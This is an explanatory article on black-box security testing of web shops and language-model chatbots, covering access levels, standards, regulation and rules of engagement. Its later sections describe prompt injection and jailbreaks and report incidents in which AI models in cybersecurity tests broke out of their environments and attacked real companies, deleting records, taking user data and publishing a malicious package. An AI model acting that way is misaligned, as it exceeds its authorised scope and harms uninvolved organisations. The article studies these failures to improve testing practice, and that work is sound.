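# Black-box security testing of software and of machine learning systems

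## What black-box security testing is

Black-box security testing means attacking a computer system from the outside, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could do to it. The tester can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs, without access to source code or internal documents. Companies commission these tests on their websites, networks and software products, and the practice now extends to machine learning models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that most publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access.

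The examples here are a web shop that sells shoes and takes card payments, and a customer-service chatbot that runs on a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies.

### Weaknesses and attackers

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The standard American guide to security testing is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its definition includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures as well as in its machines. The shop has a vulnerability if its search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database, where the text may run as a command. It also has one if the help desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing, or if its chatbot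 reveals one customer's orders to another.

An exploit is a means of using a particular vulnerability. It may be a script, a specially crafted input or, for the chatbot, a message. Many weaknesses have no working exploit because something else in the system prevents their use.

Whether a weakness matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The shop might worry about a stranger on the internet who is after card numbers, or about a warehouse employee with a login who wants to change prices. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a file server that doesn't encrypt passwords. An automated tool may rate this a moderate risk, but if the server is public and uses no passwords, an eavesdropper has little to gain.

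### How much the tester can see

Security testers have long classified tests by how much of a system's internals the tester can see. Casper and colleagues applied this classification to AI and added a category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a system was developed and how it is used.

| Access | What the tester of the web shop holds | What the tester of the chatbot holds |
|---|---|---|
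| Black-box | The public web address, and whatever pages and error messages come back | The chat window or the customers' programming interface, and the replies |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some inside information, such as a user account from the owner or a design document | The same, plus, for example, the probability the model gave to each possible next word |
| White-box | The source code | The model's weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to train it further |
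| Outside-the-box | Records of how the shop was built and runs, such as earlier test reports | Training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

Weights are the numbers in the model that are set during training. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input, and gradients measure how its output would shift if the weights or the input changed slightly.

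Grey-box access ranges from a single login to nearly everything. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, since a tester can know a lot about a chatbot's training data but only be able to send it messages. Source code is also classified differently in the two columns. The shop's code determines its behaviour, so anyone who reads the code sees the inside. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so Casper and colleagues list source code under outside-the-box access.

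Older documents use these terms slightly differently. Scarfone and colleagues, for example, define a black-box tester as someone who has the compiled program but not the source code, and grey-box testing as any mixture of black-box and white-box techniques. Testers of a web shop or a hosted chatbot rarely get even the compiled program, because it runs on the owner's machines. Deeper access to a model allows stronger attacks, so Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly.

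### Four activities that share a vocabulary

Scans, penetration tests, red team exercises and audits serve different purposes, but buyers and sellers of security work often use the terms interchangeably.

A vulnerability scan checks a system for signs of known weaknesses. The scanner identifies the programs and versions the target runs, then looks them up in a database of known flaws. This is quick, but it raises many false alarms, and someone with expertise has to interpret the results. The scanner also rates each weakness separately. Scarfone and colleagues warn that several low-risk flaws can combine into a serious one while the scanner still rates each of them low.

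In a penetration test, the tester tries to break in and find out how far an attacker could get. The tester exploits weaknesses and, in most tests, looks for combinations of them. For example, an outdated plug-in and a reused password might each look minor on the shop's scan report but together give access to the order database. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability is real, which a scan cannot do. But testers often attack live systems, and even experienced testers cannot eliminate the risk of breaking something.

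In security, a red-team exercise emulates a particular adversary to test whether that attacker would reach their goal and whether the defenders would notice. The team may telephone the help desk or walk into the building. It does not have to be thorough and may stop looking for ways in once it finds one, so its report is a poor inventory of weaknesses. People in AI use the term much more loosely, for any adversarial probing of a model or product. A developer that says it "red-teamed" its chatbot could mean months of work by specialists or an afternoon of improvised questions.

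An audit checks whether a system or an organisation meets a stated requirement. Casper and colleagues describe AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. An auditor may read policies, interview staff and use a penetration test as part of the evidence. A shop could pass its audit and lose its customer database a week later if the requirement didn't cover the weakness that exposed it. Conversely, Scarfone and colleagues consider hands-on testing less likely than a document review to find faults in security policy and configuration.

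### Where the tester stands, and who knows

The NIST guide draws two further distinctions, and neither concerns how much of the system's inside the tester can see.

External testing starts outside the organisation's defences, usually from the internet. The testers begin with public information, such as domain registrations and web pages. Internal testing starts behind the firewall, with the tester acting as an employee or as an intruder who has already got in. The organisation typically grants the tester an ordinary user's privileges, and the tester tries to gain an administrator's. If a client wants both, the external test usually comes first, because it is less useful when the testers already know the network's layout, which an outsider would not.

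The organisation's IT staff know about an overt test but not a covert one. Senior management knows about both and has given permission. Overt tests are cheaper, safer and more common. A covert test gives a better picture of everyday security, including whether anybody notices the attack, but the testers have to work slowly to stay hidden. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can tell the defenders that the attack is a test before they respond to it.

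Secrecy and access are easy to confuse, and the guide's wording adds to the confusion. Scarfone and colleagues also call overt and covert testing "white hat" and "black hat" testing, which sound like white-box and black-box testing but mean something else. Their definitions of overt and covert testing depend on what the staff know, but one introductory sentence bases the distinction on what the assessors already know about the target.

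The three choices are independent. A consultant who reads the shop's source code, attacks the public website over the internet and keeps the shop's administrators informed is carrying out an external, overt, white-box test. A contractor who plugs a laptop into a network socket in the warehouse, with no documents, no password and no warning to the staff, is carrying out an internal, covert, black-box test. In practice, though, external tests tend to be black-box and internal ones grey-box, because testers who play outsiders often receive little more than a list of internet addresses, while those who play insiders get a login and some knowledge of the network.

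### Why anyone tests blind

One reason to withhold source code from a tester is that most attackers do not have it either. A black-box test shows what an outsider can find out and achieve. It imitates an attack imperfectly, because a tester has a deadline and a client who wants its systems to keep running, while attackers can take as long as they like and need not avoid causing damage.

Another reason is that a running system can have flaws that are not visible in its code. Scarfone and colleagues point out that reading source code will not reveal defects in the interfaces between components, or problems that arise when someone compiles, installs and configures the program. The shop's code may be sound and its administration page may still have the default password. The chatbot's customers deal with a model combined with its operator's instructions, its filters and its connection to the order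 database, and the weights alone do not show how these parts behave together.

Black-box testing also lets owners protect their trade secrets. A company that won't share its model's weights with outsiders can still let them query the model. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

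Black-box testing tends to find defects less efficiently than reading the code does, and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

### From tiger teams to a trade

The practice grew out of time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from terminals that might be miles away. Until the 1960s the military could protect a computer by locking it in a guarded building, but some users of time-sharing systems had no clearance for the information inside. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the concern to a 1967 conference session, where Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency argued that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". By then the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had tried to break into some early time-sharing systems on the government's behalf.

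The Defense Department set up a task force that autumn under RAND's Willis Ware. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), named "deliberate penetration" as one of the main threats, along with accidental disclosure and physical attack. It observed that operating systems were too large and complex to test under every possible condition. It called for experts, including an external group, to inspect and test a system before it handled classified information. For sensitive systems, it also recommended that some penetration attempts be unannounced. Outside testers and covert testing were thus part of the idea from the start, but few people could read about it because the report was classified until 1975 and not widely circulated until 1979.

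In the early 1970s the teams that tried to break into systems were called tiger teams. One of them, from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE, looked for holes in the time-sharing system Multics from about 1972 to 1974, according to recollections on Multicians, a website about the system's history. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a single machine. A panel that reported to it in 1972 (Anderson, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*) was pessimistic about this. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's summary, the panel argued that tiger teams had succeeded every time they tried to get round an existing system's controls, and that patching the holes was expensive and probably futile. The panel wanted the Air Force to pay for a new design instead, with all the security functions in a small "security kernel" that experts could check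 thoroughly.

In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues describe a successful attack on another large time-sharing system. They present penetration testing as a cost-effective tool "pending the development of new design concepts", including the security kernel, and stress how much such a project teaches. This interim period was long. By MacKenzie and Pottinger's account, the way the market for secure computing worked undercut the effort to build high-assurance systems. Penetration techniques were also used offensively. In *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, Hunt (2012) calls the Defense Department the driving force behind sophisticated penetration methods and traces their use in American cyberattacks on others.

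Meanwhile, commercial firms sold security testing as a defensive service. By 2008 anyone could download BackTrack, a free collection of more than 300 security tools. The NIST guide was written for federal agencies but was also offered to private organisations, and it included advice for third-party assessors.

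## How penetration testing became expected of software makers

Firms were selling penetration tests well before there was agreement on what a test should include. Practitioners then published testing methods, governments and the card industry began to require tests, and trade bodies started vetting the firms that carry them out. Most of the requirements apply to organisations that use software, so they have mainly affected software makers through their customers. The European Union has only recently required makers themselves to test their software.

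### The public methods

NIST's 2008 guide is one of four documents that testers commonly cite. The Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), a non-profit based in Catalonia, publishes the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), whose current edition is *OSSTMM 3* (2010). A group of consultants and in-house specialists wrote *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES). Volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also a non-profit, write the *Web Security Testing Guide*.

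| Document | Authors | Scope | Level of detail | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | Two NIST staff and two consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton | An organisation's systems and networks | An 80-page overview of techniques | No new edition since September 2008 |
| OSSTMM | ISECOM, under Pete Herzog | People, buildings, wireless, telephones and data networks | What to verify in each area, and a formula for scoring the result | Version 3 from 2010; version 4 in development |
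| PTES | About 20 practitioners | A whole engagement, from first contact to report | Seven phases, with a separate technical guide | Version 1.0 from 2011 |
| Web Security Testing Guide | OWASP volunteers | Web applications and web services | Individually numbered tests | Version 4.2 from December 2020; version 5.0 in development |

The OWASP guide is the most specific. Each test has an identifier, so testers can report exactly which tests they ran. For example, in WSTG-v42-INFO-02, the second information-gathering test in version 4.2, the tester identifies the web server's software. The version number matters because identifiers can change between versions.

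PTES describes the stages of an engagement and leaves hands-on advice to its companion guide. The NIST guide covers individual techniques, but Scarfone and colleagues deliberately do not specify which ones suit which circumstances. They cover application testing only in a short appendix and say that NIST may publish a separate document on it. A firm testing the shoe shop could reasonably use PTES to organise the job, the NIST guide for the office network and the OWASP guide for the website.

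Some of this advice is dated. The NIST guide tells organisations to dial their own telephone numbers at least once a year to find forgotten modems. PTES promised a second version "soon", with several levels of intensity for clients with different needs, but the standard has had no formal update since 2011, according to dti-techs' online course *Penetration testing methodologies and frameworks*. ISECOM describes OSSTMM 4 as in active development. OWASP's guide is the most visibly maintained. Its last stable release dates from 3 December 2020, according to victoria.dev's *OWASP Web Security Testing Guide v4.2 released* (2020), a maintainer's copy of the announcement, but anyone can read the draft of version 5.0 and propose changes.

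OSSTMM is the most ambitious of the four and the most disputed. It is meant to measure security with a single score, the rav. The tester counts the openings in a target, gives credit for the controls that protect them and subtracts for the controls' flaws. A score of 100 means the controls and openings are in balance. The manual deliberately excludes risk because its authors consider judgements of risk to be biased.

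Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, argue that such a score means very little. They ask whether a computer with a flaw that requires physical access to exploit is more or less secure than a server that a flood of traffic can knock offline. The question has no answer until someone specifies the attacker and what needs protecting, as a threat model does. They conclude that testers should abandon OSSTMM. They base this on a close reading of the manual, and did not study whether testers who use it find fewer weaknesses. A firm could ignore the score and still get some use out of the manual's checklists.

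It is unclear how closely testing firms follow any of these documents. Albrecht and Jensen cite a 2015 survey of 32 providers, in which ten named OSSTMM as an influence on their own method, six PTES and three the NIST guide. Sixteen mentioned OWASP in general, but only three mentioned its testing guide. The survey is small and old, but it suggests that many firms had in-house methods that borrowed from the public ones. A client who reads "we follow industry standards" in a proposal therefore has reason to ask which standards the firm follows and how closely.

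### Who has to test

Five sets of rules show how much the duties vary.

| Rule | Who must test | What they must do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA (United States) | Federal agencies | Test and evaluate security policies, procedures and practices | As risk requires, and at least once a year |
| PCI DSS, requirement 11.4 (worldwide) | Organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data | Penetration tests, external and internal | Once a year and after any significant change |
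| FTC Safeguards Rule (United States) | Financial institutions under the Federal Trade Commission | Continuous monitoring, or penetration tests and vulnerability assessments | Penetration tests yearly; assessments at least every six months |
| DORA (European Union) | Financial entities, with the most demanding test only for those the authorities select | A general testing programme; threat-led penetration tests | Yearly for systems behind important functions; threat-led tests at least every three years |
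| Cyber Resilience Act (European Union) | Makers of hardware and software products | Security tests and reviews of the product | "Regular" |

FISMA, the American law on federal information security, is older than the NIST guide and was one of the reasons for writing it. OMB.report's *44 USC 3554* requires agencies to test management, operational and technical controls to find out whether security policies and practices work, but it does not specifically call for a break-in. Another section, reproduced by GovInfo, requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency, which must also include testing.

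The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that binds merchants through their contracts with banks and card companies. It would apply to the shoe shop, and it specifies the test in much more detail. As listed in OWASP's *Penetration Testing Methodologies* under its older number, 11.3, the requirement calls for an industry-accepted approach and for tests of both applications and networks. The tests must cover the systems that handle card data and any other critical systems. Many companies isolate their card systems so that less of the business falls under the standard, and the tester must then also check that the isolation works.

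"Industry-accepted" is a loose term. Albrecht and Jensen want testers to abandon OSSTMM, but they say the card industry's guidance names it as one of five accepted methodologies, so a merchant can still use it to satisfy this part of the requirement.

The Safeguards Rule stems from a 1999 law on financial privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first issued the rule in 2002, according to the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The 2021 amendments added the testing schedule. Under the text in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an institution needs yearly penetration tests and six-monthly vulnerability assessments only if it lacks effective continuous monitoring. The assessments check for publicly known weaknesses, and the institution must repeat them whenever its operations change materially.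 The shoe shop would normally fall outside the rule, but it could come under it by issuing its own credit card.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial entities since January 2025. Article 25 lists penetration testing as one of many possible tests in the general testing programme, alongside scans, questionnaires and source code reviews. Article 26 adds threat-led penetration testing for institutions that the authorities select. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the institution, and testers then imitate those attackers' methods against its live systems. By the previous section's definitions, this is a red-team exercise rather than a penetration test. The EU modelled these tests on TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 so that a test in one country would count in another.

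The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software makers as such. Annex I requires the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements" to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of its security. This duty would fall on the company that sells the shoe shop its till software, not on the shop. The act's main obligations apply from December 2027. The annex doesn't mention penetration tests or set an interval, so makers have considerable freedom in how they comply.

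None of the five rules requires black-box testing. PCI DSS comes closest by requiring external and internal tests, but those terms describe only where the tester starts. A threat-led test under DORA resembles a black-box test, since the testers act as outsiders and the defenders don't know about it, but the few insiders who run the exercise may give testers who get stuck information or access. An organisation that buys a black-box test to meet one of these rules has therefore chosen that level of access itself, perhaps because it is more realistic or costs less to arrange.

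### Who checks the testers

A client that cannot break into its own systems cannot easily judge whether someone else has tried hard enough. Some rules address this by setting conditions for testers. DORA's conditions for people who carry out threat-led tests include expertise, a good reputation and insurance. ISECOM sells certificates to individual testers who pass a practical exam.

CREST, an industry body that began in Britain, accredits whole firms. It assesses them against a Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard and has a complaints and discipline process for accredited firms. Accreditation gives clients some assurance about how a firm works, but it cannot guarantee that any particular test was thorough.

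In July 2026 CREST added an optional set of requirements for firms that use AI in their testing. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026), in the trade publication *Infosecurity Magazine*, reports that firms are independently assessed on whether they use AI responsibly and securely, both internally and in client work. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told the magazine that, unlike a voluntary agreement, the accreditation can be enforced through CREST's discipline process. A CREST working group had already produced AI principles and a charter, which more than 100 organisations signed.

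By then the practice was already common. In a CREST report from March 2026, 69% of security providers said they used AI in their daily services, and 76% had increased their use over the previous year. The first ten firms received the new accreditation about five weeks after its launch. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass.

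The accreditation covers the use of AI in testing, such as using a language model to help look for vulnerabilities in the shoe shop's website. Although its name may suggest otherwise, it does not cover the testing of AI systems, so it doesn't show whether a firm knows how to attack the shop's chatbot. It mainly checks governance, and a firm can control its AI tools carefully but still miss weaknesses that a better tester would find.

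### Tests bought for the certificate

Critics of mandatory testing object that it makes companies want the certificate much more than the findings. A company that needs proof of a test by December has good reason to choose a cheap, narrow one, since a thorough test would give it more to fix. The results also go out of date quickly. If the shoe shop passes in March and replaces its checkout page in April, the March report doesn't cover the new page.

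Practitioners themselves have made part of this complaint. According to PTES's *FAQ*, the standard grew out of a discussion in early 2009 about the value of penetration testing "(or lack of)". The founders believed that clients were getting low-quality work because nobody had defined what a test should contain. Most of them worked for companies that sold security services, so they knew the market but stood to gain from higher standards. They gave no figures on how common poor tests were.

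Deadlines limit how much a test can cover, even when it is done in good faith, and some testers can work only at night or in a short agreed window. Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing applications throughout development, and again after significant updates or when the threats change.

A fixed method can narrow a test further. Albrecht and Jensen give the example of a methodology that leaves out IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. A tester who follows it exactly will miss every attack made over IPv6. They accept that fixed methods are useful because many targets are similar, but they warn against treating a completed checklist as a full understanding of the target.

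The case for mandatory testing starts from the fact that many companies would otherwise get a worse test or none. The PTES founders wanted a minimum that clients could demand and firms would have to meet, with more intensive levels for organisations that needed them. Albrecht and Jensen quote textbook authors who similarly argue that a set procedure keeps testers consistent and stops them from fixating on one line of attack when the usual ones fail. Benson argues for accreditation on the grounds that buyers increasingly want independent assurance and that an enforceable standard can win back the market's trust. He runs the body that sells the accreditation, but clients do gain something from being able to complain to a third party.

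The rules also address part of the objection about timing. PCI DSS requires a new test after a significant change, so the shop's new checkout page should trigger one, and the Safeguards Rule favours continuous monitoring over any yearly test. Narrow scope is harder to fix by regulation, because the organisation paying for the test usually decides what it covers. DORA goes furthest on this, requiring the authorities to validate the scope that a financial institution proposes for a threat-led test.

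## Getting permission and setting the limits of a test

Breaking into a computer is usually a crime unless the owner has agreed to it, so a penetration test starts with a document called the rules of engagement. A NIST bulletin about the agency's testing guide (2008) defines these rules as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out a security test, settled before the test starts.

The guide includes a template for rules of engagement. Like an ordinary test plan, these rules describe what the testers will do, but they also authorise things that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as attacking its servers. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers whenever a test is intrusive and having at least the head of the test team and a senior manager sign the rules.

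### From the objective to the captured data

Most of the other decisions depend on the test's objective. If the shoe shop wants to know whether a stranger could reach its card data, the test needs to cover as many routes as possible. A test of whether its staff would notice a break-in needs to be covert, and the testers can leave many weaknesses unexplored.

The two sides then define the system under test, the exact thing the testers may attack. The guide advises listing the machines by internet address, along with an exclusion list of machines to leave alone, such as a payroll database that the business can't risk losing. The testers should look up who owns the public addresses, because a client can get its own list wrong. If the shop rents its servers from a hosting company, it can't give permission on that company's behalf. Anyone else who owns part of the network usually has to consent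 in writing too.

The client also decides what to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they get little more than those addresses. The guide's advice to start by testing from outside matters most when the same people test from both outside and inside, because they can't forget what they learned inside.

The rules also describe the permitted techniques in some detail. If the testers may crack passwords, the rules should specify how the testers will obtain those passwords. The rules should also cover whether the testers may install or change files on the target, and what happens to those files afterwards. Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions worded "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". Testers who will try to walk into the warehouse should carry a signed form to show to guards or the police.

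Another choice is whether to test the production system, which customers use, or a copy. A test on the production system can take it down or expose customers' data to the testers. A copy with invented customer data avoids both problems, but copies usually differ from the original in some settings, so the testers may miss weaknesses. The guide suggests using a copy for any technique that is likely to cause an outage. For other techniques, the shop might accept a test of the production system at night, when few people are buying shoes. The test should also be scheduled to avoid upgrades.

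Testers may agree to stop once they reach a certain level of access, or when their next step would do damage. In the shop's order database, they might open one dummy record and go no further. Other stop conditions include an outage, or signs that a real intruder is already in the network. In either case, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the testers leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds, and that the rules establish who can let them resume.

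The testers and the client have to be able to reach each other quickly. The template includes a table of contacts, which should list the organisation's incident response team. The client also records which addresses the attacks will come from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. In a covert test, someone has to stop the staff from reporting a breach to outsiders. Testers should tell the named contact about some findings immediately, such as gaining administrator rights on a critical system, instead of waiting for the final report.

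Finally, the rules cover the data that the testers capture. Their notes would be very useful to an attacker, so the guide recommends encrypting them, restricting access and destroying them securely when they are no longer needed. Some clients bar outside testers from accessing the data after the final report. Captured network traffic may also contain employees' private information, which is another reason to consult lawyers beforehand. The testers should log every action, with the time, tool and command, to protect themselves if the client later blames them for an outage.

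### What an AI system adds

A test of the shop's chatbot needs all of these decisions and several more. The rules must also fix the model version and settings for the length of the test, or the testers may find a weakness that nobody can reproduce a few days later. The settings include the operator's instructions and the amount of randomness in the replies. If another company hosts the model, that company may update it even if the shop changes nothing.

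The two sides also need to agree on whether to test with the filters on. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), AI systems often combine several programs, which may provide the user interface, add text to the user's message, filter inputs and outputs, or enforce usage limits. Testers see what the shop's customers would see if the filters are on, and learn what the model might do if an attacker got past the filters when they are off. Either setup can be sensible to test, but the results are not interchangeable.

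A language model can give different replies to the same message, so an attack that fails once may work on the twentieth try. More attempts can therefore reveal more weaknesses, but each one costs money. The client and the testers should agree on a query budget and check that the provider's usage limits allow it. *Masterkey*, a study that the Copyright Office reviewed, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Ernie was built mainly for Chinese and repeated failed attacks led to account suspensions.

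Permission is also harder to obtain because a chatbot's parts have several owners. The shop controls the order database, a software firm may have built the application, and the model belongs to its provider. The chatbot may also read suppliers' web pages. In prompt injection, a language model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. To test for this, the testers would need a supplier's consent to put such instructions on its real page, or they could use a copy that they control.

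The provider's terms of use may forbid probing even if the shop has agreed to it. The provider will see a stream of hostile messages from the shop's account and may suspend the account, taking the chatbot offline for customers. It is therefore sensible to get the provider's written consent and to use a separate account for the test.

### Testers without an invitation

Many people who look for weaknesses in AI products have no agreement authorizing their work. In the United States, the main criminal law they worry about is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the act.

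The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good-faith security research narrowly. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner is not acting in good faith.

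Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. A researcher who opens an account with the chatbot under a false name would therefore be unlikely to face charges for that alone. Reading other customers' orders would be riskier, because the policy still allows charges against people who knowingly enter parts of a system that are off limits to them.

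The protection has gaps. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions* quotes the policy as saying that the government "should decline prosecution". This is an instruction to prosecutors and could change without a new law. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil liability, so a company can still sue. It is also unclear whether the policy would cover someone who tests the chatbot for racial bias, since bias is not obviously a security flaw.

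Copyright law raises a separate problem, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) records that nobody opposed renewing the exemption for good-faith security research. Its supporters cited work on voting machines and smartphones, among other devices.

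Researchers also asked for a new exemption for AI "trustworthiness" research, which covers bias and other harmful outputs. The Register recommended refusing it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. The refusal did not ban the research. The Register called it valuable and thought that section 1201 probably didn't apply to it. In her view, providers' control over their own services held researchers back, and an exemption would not change that.

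In one of her examples, the image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher after he reported that its system reproduced existing images. He opened two more accounts to finish the project. The Register concluded that opening a new account with valid credentials does not count as getting round a technical measure.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and usage limits but supported the exemption. It argued that section 1201 could apply when a researcher uses a jailbreak, a message designed to get round a model's restrictions, to extract the operator's hidden instructions. It also gave weight to researchers who said the law discouraged them, whereas the Register wanted specific examples of abandoned projects and found none. She also had reservations about authorising research on other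 people's servers without their consent, partly because AI queries cost the provider money. Her argument about causes is persuasive, but it leaves researchers with an official opinion that they are probably safe, which would protect them less than an exemption if a company sued.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask AI developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for the research. They argue that suspensions distort what gets studied. Independent researchers concentrate on Meta's open models, which they can download and attack on their own machines without losing an account. They also put the cost of suspended accounts at hundreds of dollars, though the U.S. Copyright Office noted that they gave no source for this. One difficulty is that a researcher's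 messages can look exactly like an abuser's, so the provider needs a way to tell them apart.

By late 2026, the US government's protections for testers were the prosecutors' policy and the exemption for security research, which is up for renewal in 2027. Neither gives a tester the right to keep an account. Companies could be much more generous to evaluators they had chosen. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate tests in which Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations' systems. METR would have wide access to test records for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The contract covered only METR, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for anyone who followed the rules.

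### When a test reached real companies

OpenAI made the first disclosure of this kind in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

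Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

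The company reported three incidents on 30 July. Its first search had missed some records, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, even after recognising that the company was real |
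| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, then a security company's database | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Nearly every decision in NIST's template corresponds to something that went wrong here. The instructions did not define the system under test. Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, confirms that none of them specified which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag. There was no exclusion list either. Checking who owned the fictional company's web address would have turned up the real company, and checking the network before the test would have revealed the open connection.

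The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody was monitoring them closely enough to intervene. The early version of Opus 4.6 also had no working way to give up. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, which made the network boundary much more important.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not detected anything. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

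It is uncertain how much a clearer scope would have helped. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. By September, the company had changed its assessment, concluding that the models had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

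It reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when given more clues that it had no authorisation, so a written limit might have made a difference for that model. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and held back from attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

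Anthropic also built simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In the capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These were simulations, and the newer models always wrote that the exercise appeared to be simulated before doing anything harmful, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Even so, they are far too high for anyone to rely on instructions alone. A human tester who signs the rules of engagement can lose a job or face prosecution for ignoring them. When the tester is a model, the network also needs to enforce the limits, and someone has to watch the test and be able to stop it.

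Other organisations had similar incidents. In August, Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (2026) reported that Meta was investigating how one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had reached the internet and hacked companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities, according to MediaPost's *Google* (2026).

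Disconnecting the test from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but some testers want internet access because it makes the test more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Testers who allow such access have to decide in advance which outside systems the model may contact, and block the rest.

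## Running a black-box test on ordinary software, and what such tests find

Once both sides have signed the rules of engagement, the testers look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, partly by hand and partly with automated tools. In studies that ran several methods on the same software, each method found many flaws that the others missed.

### Four phases and a loop

The NIST guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though it says other divisions also work. Planning covers the goals and the rules of engagement and involves no contact with the target.

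Discovery starts with gathering information. Suppose the shoe shop hires testers to run a black-box test of its website and gives them only the address. They find out which machines are behind it and which services those machines offer to the internet, such as web pages, email or remote administration. Many programs send their name and version to anyone who connects, which the testers record. They also browse the site as customers would and list every place that accepts input, including the search box, the login form, the product reviews and the checkout. A firewall normally filters their traffic, so they learn much less from scanning than someone inside the shop's network would.

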